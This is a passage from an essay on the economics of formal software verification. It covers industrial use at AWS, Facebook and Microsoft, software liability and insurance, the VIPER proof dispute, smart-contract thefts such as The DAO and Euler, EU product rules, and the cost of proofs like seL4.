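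V became important once the specifications existed, because engineers could try a change on the model before touching a system that had to keep running. According to the 2015 version of the paper, *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, they removed locks and relaxed the required order of messages, which they "would not have dared to do" without model checking. Newcombe used one specification to find a change that greatly reduced the time a system took to store data. The models also exposed bad ideas with little effort. An S3 team, for example, learned that some of its planned optimisations would have introduced bugs.

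To win over other engineers, Newcombe called his presentation "Debugging Designs" and at first avoided the words "formal", "verification" and "proof". By the time of the 2015 article, seven teams had used TLA+ on ten large systems, and managers were setting aside time for it in their annual plans. All this work concerned designs, and engineers who asked how they could know that the code matched the design were told that they couldn't.

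### Faster code at Amazon

In 2015, Amazon engineers reported that colleagues at every level could get useful results from TLA+ in two to three weeks. But *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (2025), which covers the following decade, says that many engineers struggled with TLA+ as its use spread. The early users were probably unusually keen, since they had often volunteered and some had learned it at weekends.

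AWS turned to P, an existing language that it has developed further since 2019. In P, engineers describe a system as a set of communicating state machines, which is how most of them already thought about their services. The S3 team used P for a risky change to the service's index, intended to make every read return the latest version of a file. Before the change, a program that stored a file and read it straight back might receive the old version. Using P, the team found several design bugs early in the work. Since 2023, a tool called PObserve has compared the logs of running systems with their P specifications. This helps engineers check that the code matches the design, but it covers only behaviour that actually occurs.

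The 2025 article gives figures for the gain in speed in two examples. In one, the database Aurora needed two network round trips, or four messages in sequence, to commit some transactions. By modelling the protocol in P and TLA+, engineers found a safe way to commit them in one and a half round trips, or three messages. If messages account for nearly all the delay, the change cuts it by about a quarter.

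The other example is a proof about the code itself. AWS engineers rewrote parts of RSA, a widely used encryption method, for the company's own Graviton 2 processor, and proved the new code correct with the proof assistant HOL Light. Throughput rose by up to 94 per cent. The proof made such an aggressive rewrite acceptable, even though hand-optimised cryptographic code is easy to get subtly wrong and a mistake could endanger every customer who relies on it.

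### A guarantee for customers

AWS customers write access policies that state who may use their data. These are easy to get wrong because one rule can override another. For example, a hospital's policy might allow requests from its own network, allow requests from its auditor, and deny any request that isn't encrypted. A tester could try a few requests to see whether anyone outside the hospital's network can read the files. Zelkova, a tool AWS built for such questions, translates the policy and the question into a formula. SMT solvers then look for values of the network, the requester and the encryption setting that describe an outside request matching at least one "allow" rule and no "deny" rule. Here they would find an encrypted request from the auditor's home. If no such values exist, no outside request can succeed, including those nobody thought to try.

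Customers would seldom write the logical questions themselves, so AWS has its own services generate them. Rungta (2022), *A billion SMT queries a day*, an edited talk by a director of applied science at AWS, presents this as the company's main innovation. When a customer changes the policy on a store of files, S3 can use Zelkova to check whether the new policy grants public access. AWS incurs the specification cost, S, once for each question and spreads it over all its customers. Amazon Science's *Custom policy checks help democratize automated reasoning* describes a later feature that lets a company set its own security standard and block policies that fail it before anyone deploys them.

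By 2022 the solvers were handling a billion queries a day, up from about a thousand five years earlier. The University of Washington's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* now gives roughly the same figure for a single solver, cvc5, across several AWS products, some of which check the output of AI systems. These totals reflect automation more than demand, because Zelkova sends each query to several solvers at once and takes the first answer, and AWS services repeat their checks without anyone requesting them.

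Reliability at this volume takes continual work, and upkeep, M, can include the prover as well as the proofs. If the solvers can't answer within 30 seconds, the S3 service treats the files as public and blocks access, which could lock out legitimate users who had changed nothing. When AWS tested a new version of cvc5 on about 15,000 queries, it solved some that its predecessor couldn't but ran out of time on others that its predecessor had solved. The developers fixed the cause, but the new solver still took twice as long on many easy queries, so AWS kept both.

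AWS markets the result as *Provable Security*, though outsiders can't easily tell how many sales it has brought in. When a customer's own policy exposes its data, much of the loss falls on the customer, so AWS's share, s, may be small. The guarantee's value to customers is therefore a more convincing reason for AWS to pay for these checks than its own expected losses.

### Infer and the empty list of fixes

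Facebook, now Meta, struggled instead to get developers to act on its tool's findings. In 2013 the company bought the start-up behind the code analyser Infer. At first, the company ran Infer every night on the whole Android codebase. The Infer team went through the results and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) reports that almost none of them acted, although the team believed that fewer than 20 per cent of the reports were false alarms.

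The team then ran the same analysis on each change when a developer submitted it for review. Infer posted its findings as comments beside those of human reviewers, and the share of issues that developers fixed rose from near zero to over 70 per cent.

Developers weren't surprised, because a report from the nightly run interrupted their work and made them recall code they might not have looked at for months. Sometimes the person responsible had left the company. During review, the developer was already thinking about the code and could usually see why the report was relevant.

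This wasn't a controlled experiment. The nightly lists covered old code, where a fault might have survived because it rarely mattered, while the comments were about new faults that were easier to fix. Still, the analysis and its rate of false alarms stayed the same, so better logic can't explain the increase.

Infer could report faults during code review only because it was fast. A full analysis could take over an hour, but the team aimed for 15 to 20 minutes on each change. Infer summarises what each procedure requires and what it may return, then uses that summary wherever other code calls the procedure. After a change, it can reuse most of the summaries. The summaries also let it follow faults across many procedures. In OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, it traced one fault through 61 steps.

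The best place to report a flaw depends on who reads the report. Zoncolan, Facebook's analyser for security flaws in website code, also gives security engineers lists of flaws across the whole codebase. The engineers do act on these lists, because sorting through them is part of their job. Over six months, the lists led to action on 122 severe flaws. Checks during code review stopped 211, although only about a third of Zoncolan's flaw categories were switched on for those checks.

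Infer also helped Facebook convert the Android app's News Feed to do several things at once. The change risked data races, where two parts of a program use the same memory at the same time and at least one changes it. Infer's developers were working on a tool that would prove the absence of races, but it was a year from launch. They gave up that goal and quickly built RacerD, which reports likely races but may miss some. Developers fixed more than 2,500 of the races it reported in the year to March 2018. One Android engineer said that without Infer, the conversion "would not have been tenable". Facebook got much of V without proving that the code was free of races.

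### The rise and retirement of Static Driver Verifier

Microsoft's interest began with device drivers, the programs that let Windows control printers, disks and other hardware. Hardware makers write many of these drivers, but the drivers run inside the core of Windows, where one fault can crash the whole computer. In early 2000, Microsoft researchers started SLAM, a project to check whether a program uses another program's interface correctly, as Ball, Cook and colleagues (2004) describe in *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier*.

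One such rule is that a driver must alternately acquire and release a lock. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* (2011) gives the example of a driver that acquires the lock if x is greater than 0, does some work, and releases the lock if x is greater than 0. SLAM begins with a simplified program that keeps the driver's branches but tracks only whether the lock is held. In this version each branch can go either way, so SLAM finds a path that skips the acquisition and still reaches the release. It then tests whether the real driver could follow that path. It couldn't, because x would have to be greater than 0 at the second branch but not at the first. SLAM adds "x > 0" to the facts it tracks, tries again, and proves that the driver obeys the rule.

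Because these rules were narrow, they took less computation to check. Most concern the order in which a driver calls Windows functions, so SLAM can ignore nearly all the driver's data. Microsoft could also spread the cost of writing a rule over thousands of drivers. If a rule cost $20,000 to write and debug, checking it on 2,000 drivers would bring the cost to $10 per driver. Driver developers wrote no specifications. They ran a packaged tool, Static Driver Verifier (SDV), which showed a path through the code for each violation.

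Microsoft gradually needed fewer specialists, too. A senior manager once said that it took a PhD to develop the rules. Of the more than 210 rules that shipped with SDV 2.0 in 2009, formal verification experts wrote only 60, while ordinary engineers and interns wrote or adapted the rest. When designers of a new driver interface found a rule hard to express, they tried to simplify the interface.

During the development of Windows 7, Microsoft ran Static Driver Verifier (SDV) after all its other checking tools and found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers. Between 90 and 98 per cent of SDV's bug reports were correct, depending on the type of driver. Microsoft fixed every bug it found in its own drivers but had no reliable figures on fixes to drivers written by other firms. Although no regulator had imposed a mandate on Microsoft, it required its hardware partners to provide results from SDV, from an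 older analyser called Code Analysis, or from both, to have their drivers certified for Windows Server.

SDV later lost this position. The Windows driver consultancy OSR (2020) reported that nobody there had managed to run it since installing the 2019 version of Microsoft's programming tools. Microsoft later withdrew SDV from the driver kit for Windows 11 24H2 (*SDV Deprecation Announcement*). It now lists SDV as unsupported, and its certification requirements specify versions of a replacement, CodeQL, for releases up to Windows 11 26H1.

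Microsoft gave several reasons in its announcement for switching to CodeQL. A dedicated team at its subsidiary GitHub maintains CodeQL's engine, the tool works on a wider range of driver projects, and developers can write their own queries for it. Microsoft also considered the switch the right way to balance its resources, though it admitted that CodeQL couldn't yet match SDV's rules or ease of use. CodeQL treats a program as a database and searches it for specified patterns, so a clean result is generally weaker than SLAM's proof that no path breaks a rule.

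Upkeep, M, therefore seems to have been the main cause. Driver developers who replied to Microsoft's announcement supported that reading. One blamed years of neglect, another said that SDV and Code Analysis had begun to miss serious errors they used to catch, and a third said SDV had found fewer and fewer useful things. SDV's success may also have contributed. It had found about one bug per sample driver in an early version of the driver kit, but only a few in all the drivers of that type by Windows 7. Once developers have fixed the common mistakes, a checker finds fewer bugs for the effort it requires, even if it still deters new mistakes.

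The same developer warned that CodeQL would get little use because it ran separately from the normal build. Facebook had already run into this problem with its nightly lists.

### What the companies had in common

These projects differ in logic, but all of them kept the cost low for each use.

| Tool | Who writes the specification | Time to a result | What shares the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLA+ at AWS | The system's engineers | Often two to three weeks for a first specification, including learning | All requests to the service |
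| Zelkova | AWS | Under a second to tens of seconds | All customers' policies |
| Infer | The tool's developers | 15 to 20 minutes | All code changes |
| SDV | Mostly Microsoft staff | Up to 20 minutes per rule and driver | Thousands of drivers |

Zelkova, Infer and SDV run automatically and require little or no work from the people whose work they check. *RacerD* lists similar qualities that the tool's users valued: speed, the ability to handle large codebases, little preparation, and reports worth acting on. TLA+ requires much more work from engineers, and AWS has used it where one design supports an enormous service.

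All three companies also employed specialists who could adapt the tools. Facebook's analysts could change their plans when the Android team needed help, and AWS could work with a solver's developers on a fault that affected its customers. A smaller firm would have to buy that expertise or wait for someone else to supply it. SDV had the other advantages in its best years but declined when Microsoft put its resources elsewhere.

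### The small share of code they verify

These companies appear to formally verify very little of their software. The six AWS specifications in the table above total 3,031 lines and describe designs, not code. AWS uses proof mainly for critical boundaries, such as the one between customers' virtual machines and the computer that runs them. Its 2025 article includes random testing under "formal methods". Infer checks far more code, but only for certain kinds of fault. SLAM couldn't handle programs of several hundred thousand lines.

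The share of lines is a poor measure of value, though, when a few components account for most of the risk. An error in DynamoDB's replication could destroy many customers' data, while an error in an internal report might inconvenience a few employees. Companies that choose their own targets can use proof where Δp·L or V is largest and test the rest.

The objection is stronger for the failures that remain. A brief slowdown can make thousands of programs repeat their requests, and the repeats can keep a service overloaded long after the original cause is gone. AWS counts such failures among the most important causes of cloud outages. They can happen even when every component meets its specification, so the usual safety proofs don't prevent them. AWS studies the problem mainly with simulations.

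Verification is also harder to justify for smaller companies. In the example at the start of this section, modelling cost $40,000 and made it possible to save $2 million a year. A firm whose service costs $400,000 a year to run would save $20,000 a year from the same improvement, half of what the model cost.

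## Who bears the loss: liability, insurance and money held in code

Cloud companies paid for verification where a failure would have made them lose money or customers, or where a proof let them make bolder changes to a system. Many software makers have less to gain from verification, because their licences and the law leave users to bear most of the damage. The maker's share of a loss is the term s in the adoption inequality.

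### A small share buys little proof

Suppose a company can prove the components of a payroll program one at a time, and each proof would prevent an expected $100,000 of losses over the life of the product. The easiest component costs $5,000 to prove, and each one after that costs $5,000 more than the last. If the company counted everyone's losses, it would keep going through the twentieth proof, which costs as much as it saves, but in practice it counts only its own share of the losses.

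| s | Loss the maker avoids with each proof | Components it proves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | 20 |
| 0.8 | $80,000 | 16 |
| 0.05 | $5,000 | 1 |

The company completes most of the worthwhile proofs at 0.8 but stops after one component at 0.05. The 19 proofs it skips at 0.05 would have saved users $855,000 more than they cost.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the same result for companies that deploy AI agents. If each extra unit of checking costs more than the last, a deployer that bears less than the full cost of failures will check too little. Its share of that cost can fall towards zero where enforcement is lax, or where the harm is spread over many people or appears only years later.

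Banking offers some evidence that s matters. American banks generally had to refund a disputed card payment unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could usually insist that their cash machines were secure and that the customer was mistaken or lying. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud, according to Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* (2006). They think bank staff became careless because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously. The two banking systems differed in other ways too, so this is only suggestive. It does raise the possibility, missing from the table, that a company with a low s also spends its security budget badly.

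### Quality that buyers can't see

A maker might still pay for proof if customers would pay more for a verified product. Anderson and Moore explain why customers often won't, using the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market. Sellers offer fifty good cars worth $2,000 each and fifty bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer might offer the average, $1,500. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to about $1,000. Software buyers are in a similar position because they can't check a vendor's security claims. Sometimes the vendor doesn't know how secure the product is either.

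A proof could avoid this problem, because a buyer can rerun a proof checker far more easily than they can investigate how carefully a company works. But the buyer also has to judge whether the theorem describes the real product and covers the failures that matter. RATP, the Paris transport operator, employed engineers who could do that. Most buyers don't have such engineers, so they may learn little more from the words "formally verified" than from the word "secure".

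### VIPER, a chip sold as proved

One company went to court over such a claim. In 1988 Charter Technologies, a small English firm, contracted with Britain's Ministry of Defence to sell software tools for a microprocessor called VIPER. Three researchers at a Ministry laboratory, the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, had designed the chip for systems in which a computer error could kill people. Its main attraction was a mathematical proof that the design met its specification. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* reports that no other microprocessor on the market was said to have one.

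The proof was meant to connect four descriptions of the VIPER chip. The most abstract specified what each instruction should do, the second gave the steps for carrying it out, the third showed the main components, and the fourth had enough detail to manufacture the chip. One of the designers connected the first two on paper in three weeks. Avra Cohn at Cambridge then repeated this with a proof assistant called HOL, which took six person-months and more than a million inferences. She then started on the component description. By May 1988 she had a partial proof of over seven million steps and had concluded that finishing it would take much more work. Charter was already marketing VIPER, and the technical press was calling it mathematically free of design faults.

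NASA commissioned a review from Computational Logic, a Texas firm that was developing its own verified processor. The reviewers, Brock and Hunt, accepted only Cohn's proof of the first link as formal. The designers had checked the final link by simulation, after translating the description into another language without proving the translation correct. *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (1991) also identified gaps in the specification. VIPER was supposed to halt if the memory didn't respond in time, but the top-level description left this out. That description also defined addition only as an operation on strings of bits and never mentioned signed numbers, so a programmer couldn't use it to prove that a program adds −2 and 3 correctly.

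VIPER's project leader, John Kershaw, replied in a foreword to the report. Careful argument, simulation and tests of real chips had made him confident that the design was correct, but he accepted that nobody could strictly claim to have proved a physical device correct.

Charter sued the Ministry in the High Court in January 1991, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. The Ministry contested this vigorously, but Charter went into liquidation before the trial, so no judge ruled on what counts as a proof.

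Nobody had found a bug in the chips. A complete proof might not have saved Charter, because VIPER was also selling badly for other reasons. Customers didn't want to give up processors they knew, and the chip was too slow and simple for many uses. Government policy prevented the Ministry from making the chip compulsory. By the time of the lawsuit, it had been adopted for one defence project and for a system that controlled signals at Australian railway crossings.

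The reviews established that VIPER's chain of proof was incomplete. They did not settle whether a seller who advertises a "proof" promises a machine-checked one, or what a customer can recover if the proof has gaps but the product works. The Ministry could have argued that mathematicians rarely write out every logical step either. Decades later, *Software is infrastructure* (2025) still lists the weight of mathematical proofs in court as a question for research.

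### Why victims seldom recover their losses

Charter at least had a contract with the organisation it blamed. Someone harmed by faulty software faces several further obstacles, starting with the licence. Most software comes "as is", with terms that disclaim liability. The New Republic's *The Sad State of Software Liability Law* reports that American courts uphold these terms on the principle of freedom of contract. The AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional points out that sellers of physical goods once used similar disclaimers, until courts threw them out.

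AI coding tools follow the software pattern. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents covering nine of these tools. The providers consistently gave users rights in the generated code and made them responsible for its correctness. GitHub's terms for its Copilot assistant place full responsibility for suggestions on the user. Replit and Cursor require users to compensate the provider for certain claims that arise from their use of the service. Anthropic's consumer terms cap its total liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the customer has paid. A customer who has paid less than $100 and loses $100,000 because of generated code could recover at most $100 from Anthropic, so s would be at most 0.001.

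OpenAI protects some business customers against claims over its output, unless they disabled or ignored the relevant safety features. A provider could likewise deny protection to customers who disabled or ignored a proof tool. Treude found no such term, and thinks the present arrangement becomes less suitable as agents act with less supervision.

People who never signed a licence face a different obstacle. American law imposes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure others physically, but no general duty to avoid causing them purely financial loss. Courts limit this rule differently from state to state, and Farnsworth writes in *The Economic Loss Rule* that it often puzzles lawyers. The rule matters a great deal for software because a typical failure stops a business from working without injuring anybody.

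*Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser 2025) compares two software failures that each caused about $10 billion in losses. In 2017, Russian-backed hackers hid the NotPetya malware in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. In 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that disabled their computers. Both failures harmed businesses that had never dealt with the software's maker. If a court allowed all of them to sue, it would have to decide how far liability extends, from a grounded flight to a missed meeting to a lost sale.

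A victim who sues for negligence has to show that the software's maker was at fault. That is difficult when nobody has established what a reasonably careful programmer does. Since most companies don't prove their code correct, a judge is unlikely to find a company careless merely for relying on tests.

This could change if proof became cheap. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that an owner is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. This is close to the adoption inequality with s set to 1. Common practice isn't a complete defence. In 1932 Hand's court held the owners of two tugs liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though few tug owners had fitted them. A court could reason the same way about a proof tool if the victim showed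 that it would have caught the fault.

### Contracts that hold money

On a blockchain, faulty code can lose money within minutes. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, which is a ledger that many computers maintain together. The contract can hold cryptocurrency and pay it out automatically, and anyone can send it instructions. If a thief finds a sequence of instructions that empties it, usually no bank can reverse the payment, and the developers may be unable to change the code.

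The best-known early theft was from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. Investors had put in ether worth about $150 million, and in June 2016 an attacker took roughly a third of it by exploiting the way the contract handled withdrawals. The contract sent the ether before it reduced the investor's recorded balance. The recipient could be a program that responded to the payment by requesting another withdrawal before the balance was reduced.

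Suppose the attacker's balance is 10 ether. The contract sends 10, and before it can update its records, the attacker's program requests another withdrawal. The recorded balance is still 10, so the contract sends another 10, and this repeats until the attacker stops it. A specification that nobody may withdraw more than their balance would have ruled this out, and a verifier that modelled such repeated calls could have found the sequence.

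The DAO's rules kept the stolen ether locked for several weeks. In July most of the Ethereum community agreed to alter the ledger and return the money. Some members objected and continued with the unaltered ledger, now called Ethereum Classic. Victims of later thefts have seldom had a remedy like this.

Smart-contract developers often disclaim liability as firmly as other software makers, so the law doesn't explain why they pay for proofs. But they may still bear a large share of the loss from a theft, because everyone can see the theft on the ledger, customers can withdraw their remaining deposits at once, and the founders' tokens may collapse in value. The other terms in the inequality also favour proof. A contract may be only a few hundred or a few thousand lines long, which limits P. If nobody can change it after release, M is small and a missed fault is especially expensive. Customers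 can also read the published code and check that it is the code somebody proved.

These conditions have supported specialist verification companies. In 2020, with backing from the Ethereum Foundation, Runtime Verification proved properties of Ethereum's deposit contract, where people must send ether if they want to help run the network. The firm checked the compiled program, so the proof didn't depend on the compiler being correct. Certora sells a verifier for smart contracts, and Aave, a large lending service, has paid Certora to check its code repeatedly as the code changes. No reliable count exists of how many contracts have been proved.

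Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated that thieves took about $2.2 billion in 2024 and $3.4 billion in 2025. These totals are weak evidence of whether proofs work, because much of the money was lost in thefts that did not exploit errors in contract code. In the largest theft of 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. They tampered with the web page that staff used to approve transfers, so the contract received valid signatures and paid out as designed.

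Euler, a lending service, is a better test of assurance. In March 2023 an attacker drained about $197 million from it, although several security firms had audited its code. Borrowers had to keep enough collateral to cover their debts, and most operations checked that they did. A function added in 2022 let users donate part of their deposit to Euler's reserves without this check.

The attacker borrowed heavily, then donated so much collateral that the account could no longer cover its debt. Euler offered discounted collateral to users who took over failing accounts, so the attacker used a second account to take over the first and withdrew the profit. Proofs and audits of the older code couldn't rule out this attack, because it depended on the new donation function. An attempt to prove that no operation leaves a borrower short of collateral would have failed on that function.

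Sherlock, a firm that combines audits with insurance-like cover, had reviewed that function. It accepted that it had missed the fault and agreed to pay about $4.5 million, a little over 2 per cent of the loss. Euler was unusually lucky that the attacker later returned most of the money. In November 2025 thieves exploited a rounding error to take more than $100 million from Balancer, an exchange service whose code had also been audited several times.

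Writing for Runtime Verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) similarly warn in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof helps a client only if the model matches the code and the theorem matches what the client wants. The company sells that expertise, so they have an interest in saying this, but Euler's losses support the warning.

### Europe makes software a product

European law will move some losses from users to makers. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to put it into national law (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*). The directive covers stand-alone software, software as a service and AI systems (Pliauskaite, 2024, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*). Open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt.

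Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a victim has to show that a defective product caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The maker can't use a licence to avoid this liability. Three of the directive's provisions are particularly relevant to proof.

If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. For a verified product, this could include the specification, the proof and the list of assumptions. Those documents might clear the maker or show which danger it chose to leave out.

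Courts must presume a defect if, for instance, the maker refuses to disclose evidence or the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. They must also presume one if technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The maker can rebut the presumption, and a strong proof about the disputed behaviour might help.

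The maker also has a state-of-the-art defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. The defence depends on what could be known, regardless of industry practice, so it becomes harder to use if an available verifier would have exposed the defect. Member states may restrict the defence for some products.

The directive covers only some kinds of damage. Suppose an AI-written update to a heating app switches off frost protection, and burst pipes ruin a family's carpets and the stock of the shop downstairs. The directive lets the family claim for its carpets but gives the shop no claim for its stock, because it excludes property used only for business. Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products* (2024) notes that property with both private and professional uses is covered. Purely financial losses aren't covered, so most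 of the losses from a disaster like CrowdStrike's would still fall outside the directive. The directive raises s much more for heating apps and medical devices than for payroll programs.

The Cyber Resilience Act imposes duties and fines. Since 11 September 2026, makers of products with digital elements have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a maker must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident.

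Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). Makers will have to design products securely and deal with vulnerabilities throughout a support period. Older products are generally exempt from these duties unless the maker substantially modifies them after that date. Addleshaw Goddard notes, however, that the reporting rules already apply to older products, even those the maker no longer supports. Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

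Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* records that EU lawmakers have aligned the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement with the Cyber Resilience Act, in a change that applies from 2 August 2026. The wider Digital Omnibus Package is also meant to reduce the overlapping incident reports that companies must currently send to different authorities under several laws, according to Conventus Law.

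Makers can comply with the Cyber Resilience Act through ordinary testing and review, without formal verification. The Act may still give them an indirect reason to use it, because fines raise the maker's share of a loss and breaking a mandatory safety rule can help a claimant under the Product Liability Directive.

### American proposals and the fear of ruin

The United States has debated similar reforms for years. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, created by Congress, proposed making developers liable for security vulnerabilities. According to a Lawfare discussion, the Biden administration also called for developers to pay for harm caused by defects in its March 2023 cybersecurity strategy, on the grounds that the market gave them too little incentive to prevent that harm.

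Musser criticises liability proposals that cover only security vulnerabilities. They could make the Ukrainian accounting firm liable for NotPetya, a state-backed attack it could hardly have stopped, but exempt CrowdStrike, which appears to have rushed out an untested update. They might also encourage developers to release hasty security patches that introduce other bugs. The distinction between vulnerabilities and other bugs looks particularly artificial in formal verification, because a proof that a program never reads past the end of an array rules out both a crash and a possible way in for attackers.

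Full liability could also bankrupt a careful company. Every customer receives the same code, so one mistake can harm all of them on the same day. The Solarium proposal would have capped liability at 15 per cent of annual revenue. *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software* (Musser, 2025) shows why such a cap is difficult to write. If it applies to each claimant separately, 425 large customers could together demand 6,375 per cent of a year's revenue, but a single cap on all claims means victims have to race to court before the money runs out.

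A single overall cap also limits how far liability can raise s. A company with revenue of $1 billion would pay at most $150 million. If its mistake caused $10 billion of damage, its share s would be at most 0.015. Musser prefers to let only a developer's own customers sue, as in legal malpractice, or to have one court divide a limited fund among all victims.

In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue the developers. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) questioned 24 American specialists in early 2025. The specialists thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years and had more hope for voluntary standards and rewards for disclosing risks. Their answers concern catastrophic harm and predate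 the AI advances of 2026, so they are weak evidence about ordinary software liability now.

Making AI providers liable wouldn't necessarily lead them to invest more in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), an economic model of providers and the firms that build on their systems, points out that a provider might pass the cost on through higher fees. Competition could limit this if a rival had fewer accidents and could charge less, but customers would need a way to recognise the safer provider.

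### What insurers will cover

Insurers could give makers a reason to verify by charging less for safer products, but in 2025 and 2026 they mostly tried to limit their exposure to AI. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for several kinds of professional and management cover that would bar claims arising from almost any use of AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest applies to bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury under general liability policies. Its definition of generative AI includes systems that create code, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

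A lawyer told Insurance Journal (2026) that by July more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the ISO forms. Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that regulators had approved over 41 per cent of the filings in one analysis and rejected fewer than 1 per cent. It also reports that the definitions don't distinguish between AI tools a company runs internally and services it buys from others.

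Companies may still be covered by other policies. In April 2026 Jones Day pointed out that cyber or property policies might pay if an AI failure at a logistics platform disrupted supplies. According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers are replacing vague wording with explicit cover or, more often, explicit exclusions. A company that loses its cover bears more of any damages it owes, which raises s. A small company may instead go bankrupt, as Charter did for other reasons, and leave its victims with the loss.

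A few insurers sell cover designed for AI. Armilla, which works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, assesses a system before offering cover against its failures. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard. These checks rely mainly on testing and reviews of how a company manages its risks.

No insurer appears to offer a discount for formally verified code. If an insurer expects a 2 per cent chance each year of paying out $5 million, the cover costs it $100,000 a year on average. A proof that halved that chance would let the insurer cut the premium by up to $50,000. But the insurer would need evidence that the proof reduced the risk that much, and too few verified products have led to claims for it to compare them with unverified ones.

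*Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that if AI companies become properly liable for their agents' failures, they will start competing on having enough capital to absorb losses, and on having data trustworthy enough to check agents' work against, which makes human oversight cheaper. Insurers would still worry about many claims arriving together, which Anderson and Moore gave as a reason cyber-insurance had developed slowly. Proofs can make individual failures rarer, but if thousands of policyholders relied on the same proof checker, one flaw in it could undermine all their guarantees at once.

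## What a proof costs, and how AI has changed the price

A company would not pay for a proof that cost more than it saved, even if the company bore every loss its software caused. For decades, price alone ruled out proofs for most software. In the adoption inequality, P is the cost of the first proof and M is the cost of maintaining it. AI systems have cut P sharply since 2025, but their effect on M is less certain.

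### The price in person-years

The usual reference point is seL4, an operating system kernel whose main proof was completed by a team in Australia in 2009. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines. That is about 23 lines of proof per line of code. At $250,000 per person-year, the rate in the chip example above, the proof cost $5 million, or about $575 per line of C.

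The team reported in 2009 that about nine of the 20 person-years had gone into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. The remaining 11 come to $316 per line, still far more than most companies spend on writing and testing a line of code.

CompCert, the C compiler that Airbus adopted, took less work. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts its proofs at eight times the length of the compiler, though the ratio depends on the version and on what counts as proof. Xavier Leroy, who wrote CompCert, reported in 2009 that it had taken three person-years and 42,000 lines written in the proof assistant Rocq, of which 14 per cent were the compiler's own algorithms and 76 per cent were proof. EverCrypt, a cryptographic library, took even less work per line of code. Microsoft's *Project Everest* reports that the library contains 23,000 lines of C and 18,000 lines of assembly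 code, and took roughly three person-years.

| Project | Verified code | Effort | Cost at $250,000 a year | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | 20 person-years | $5 million | $575 |
| CompCert in 2009 | About 5,900 lines of compiler | 3 person-years | $750,000 | About $130 |
| EverCrypt | 41,000 lines of C and assembly | About 3 person-years | $750,000 | $18 |

The comparison makes EverCrypt look better than it should, because its developers generated those 41,000 lines of C and assembly from 107,000 lines of code and proof that they wrote in F*, a programming language with a built-in verifier. CompCert's algorithms are in a language designed for mathematical reasoning, while seL4 is in C, where any routine may be able to change data that another relies on. Much of the difference in price therefore comes from decisions the developers made before they began the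 proof, and it is too late for a company with existing C code to make the same ones.

For existing code, *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography* (2022) gives the rule of thumb that verifying highly optimised systems usually takes months of effort for thousands of lines. Six months on 3,000 lines, for example, would cost $125,000, or about $42 per line.

Researchers tried to make verification cheaper before AI could help. Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's leaders, described one attempt in *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff*, a 2016 post on his blog, microkerneldude. Developers would write parts of a system in a new language called Cogent, and a tool would translate them into C and produce a formal description of the C, with a proof that the two matched. People could then reason about the description instead of the C. But developers still had to learn Cogent and verify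 by hand the C data structures that Cogent programs relied on.

### What happens to a proof when the code changes

Changing verified code can require more proof work. According to slides from the University of Washington, changing how programs on seL4 call one another took 17 per cent of the proof effort, though the seL4 team said the change affected less than 5 per cent of the code.

The imbalance arises because large proofs depend on invariants, statements that every routine must keep true, such as "no two programs own the same piece of memory." If a new feature needs a new invariant, engineers must prove that every existing routine preserves it, including those they didn't change. In a kernel with 200 routines, changing three can require 200 new proofs. If a first proof cost $1 million and the product needed two changes like seL4's each year, upkeep would cost $340,000 a year.

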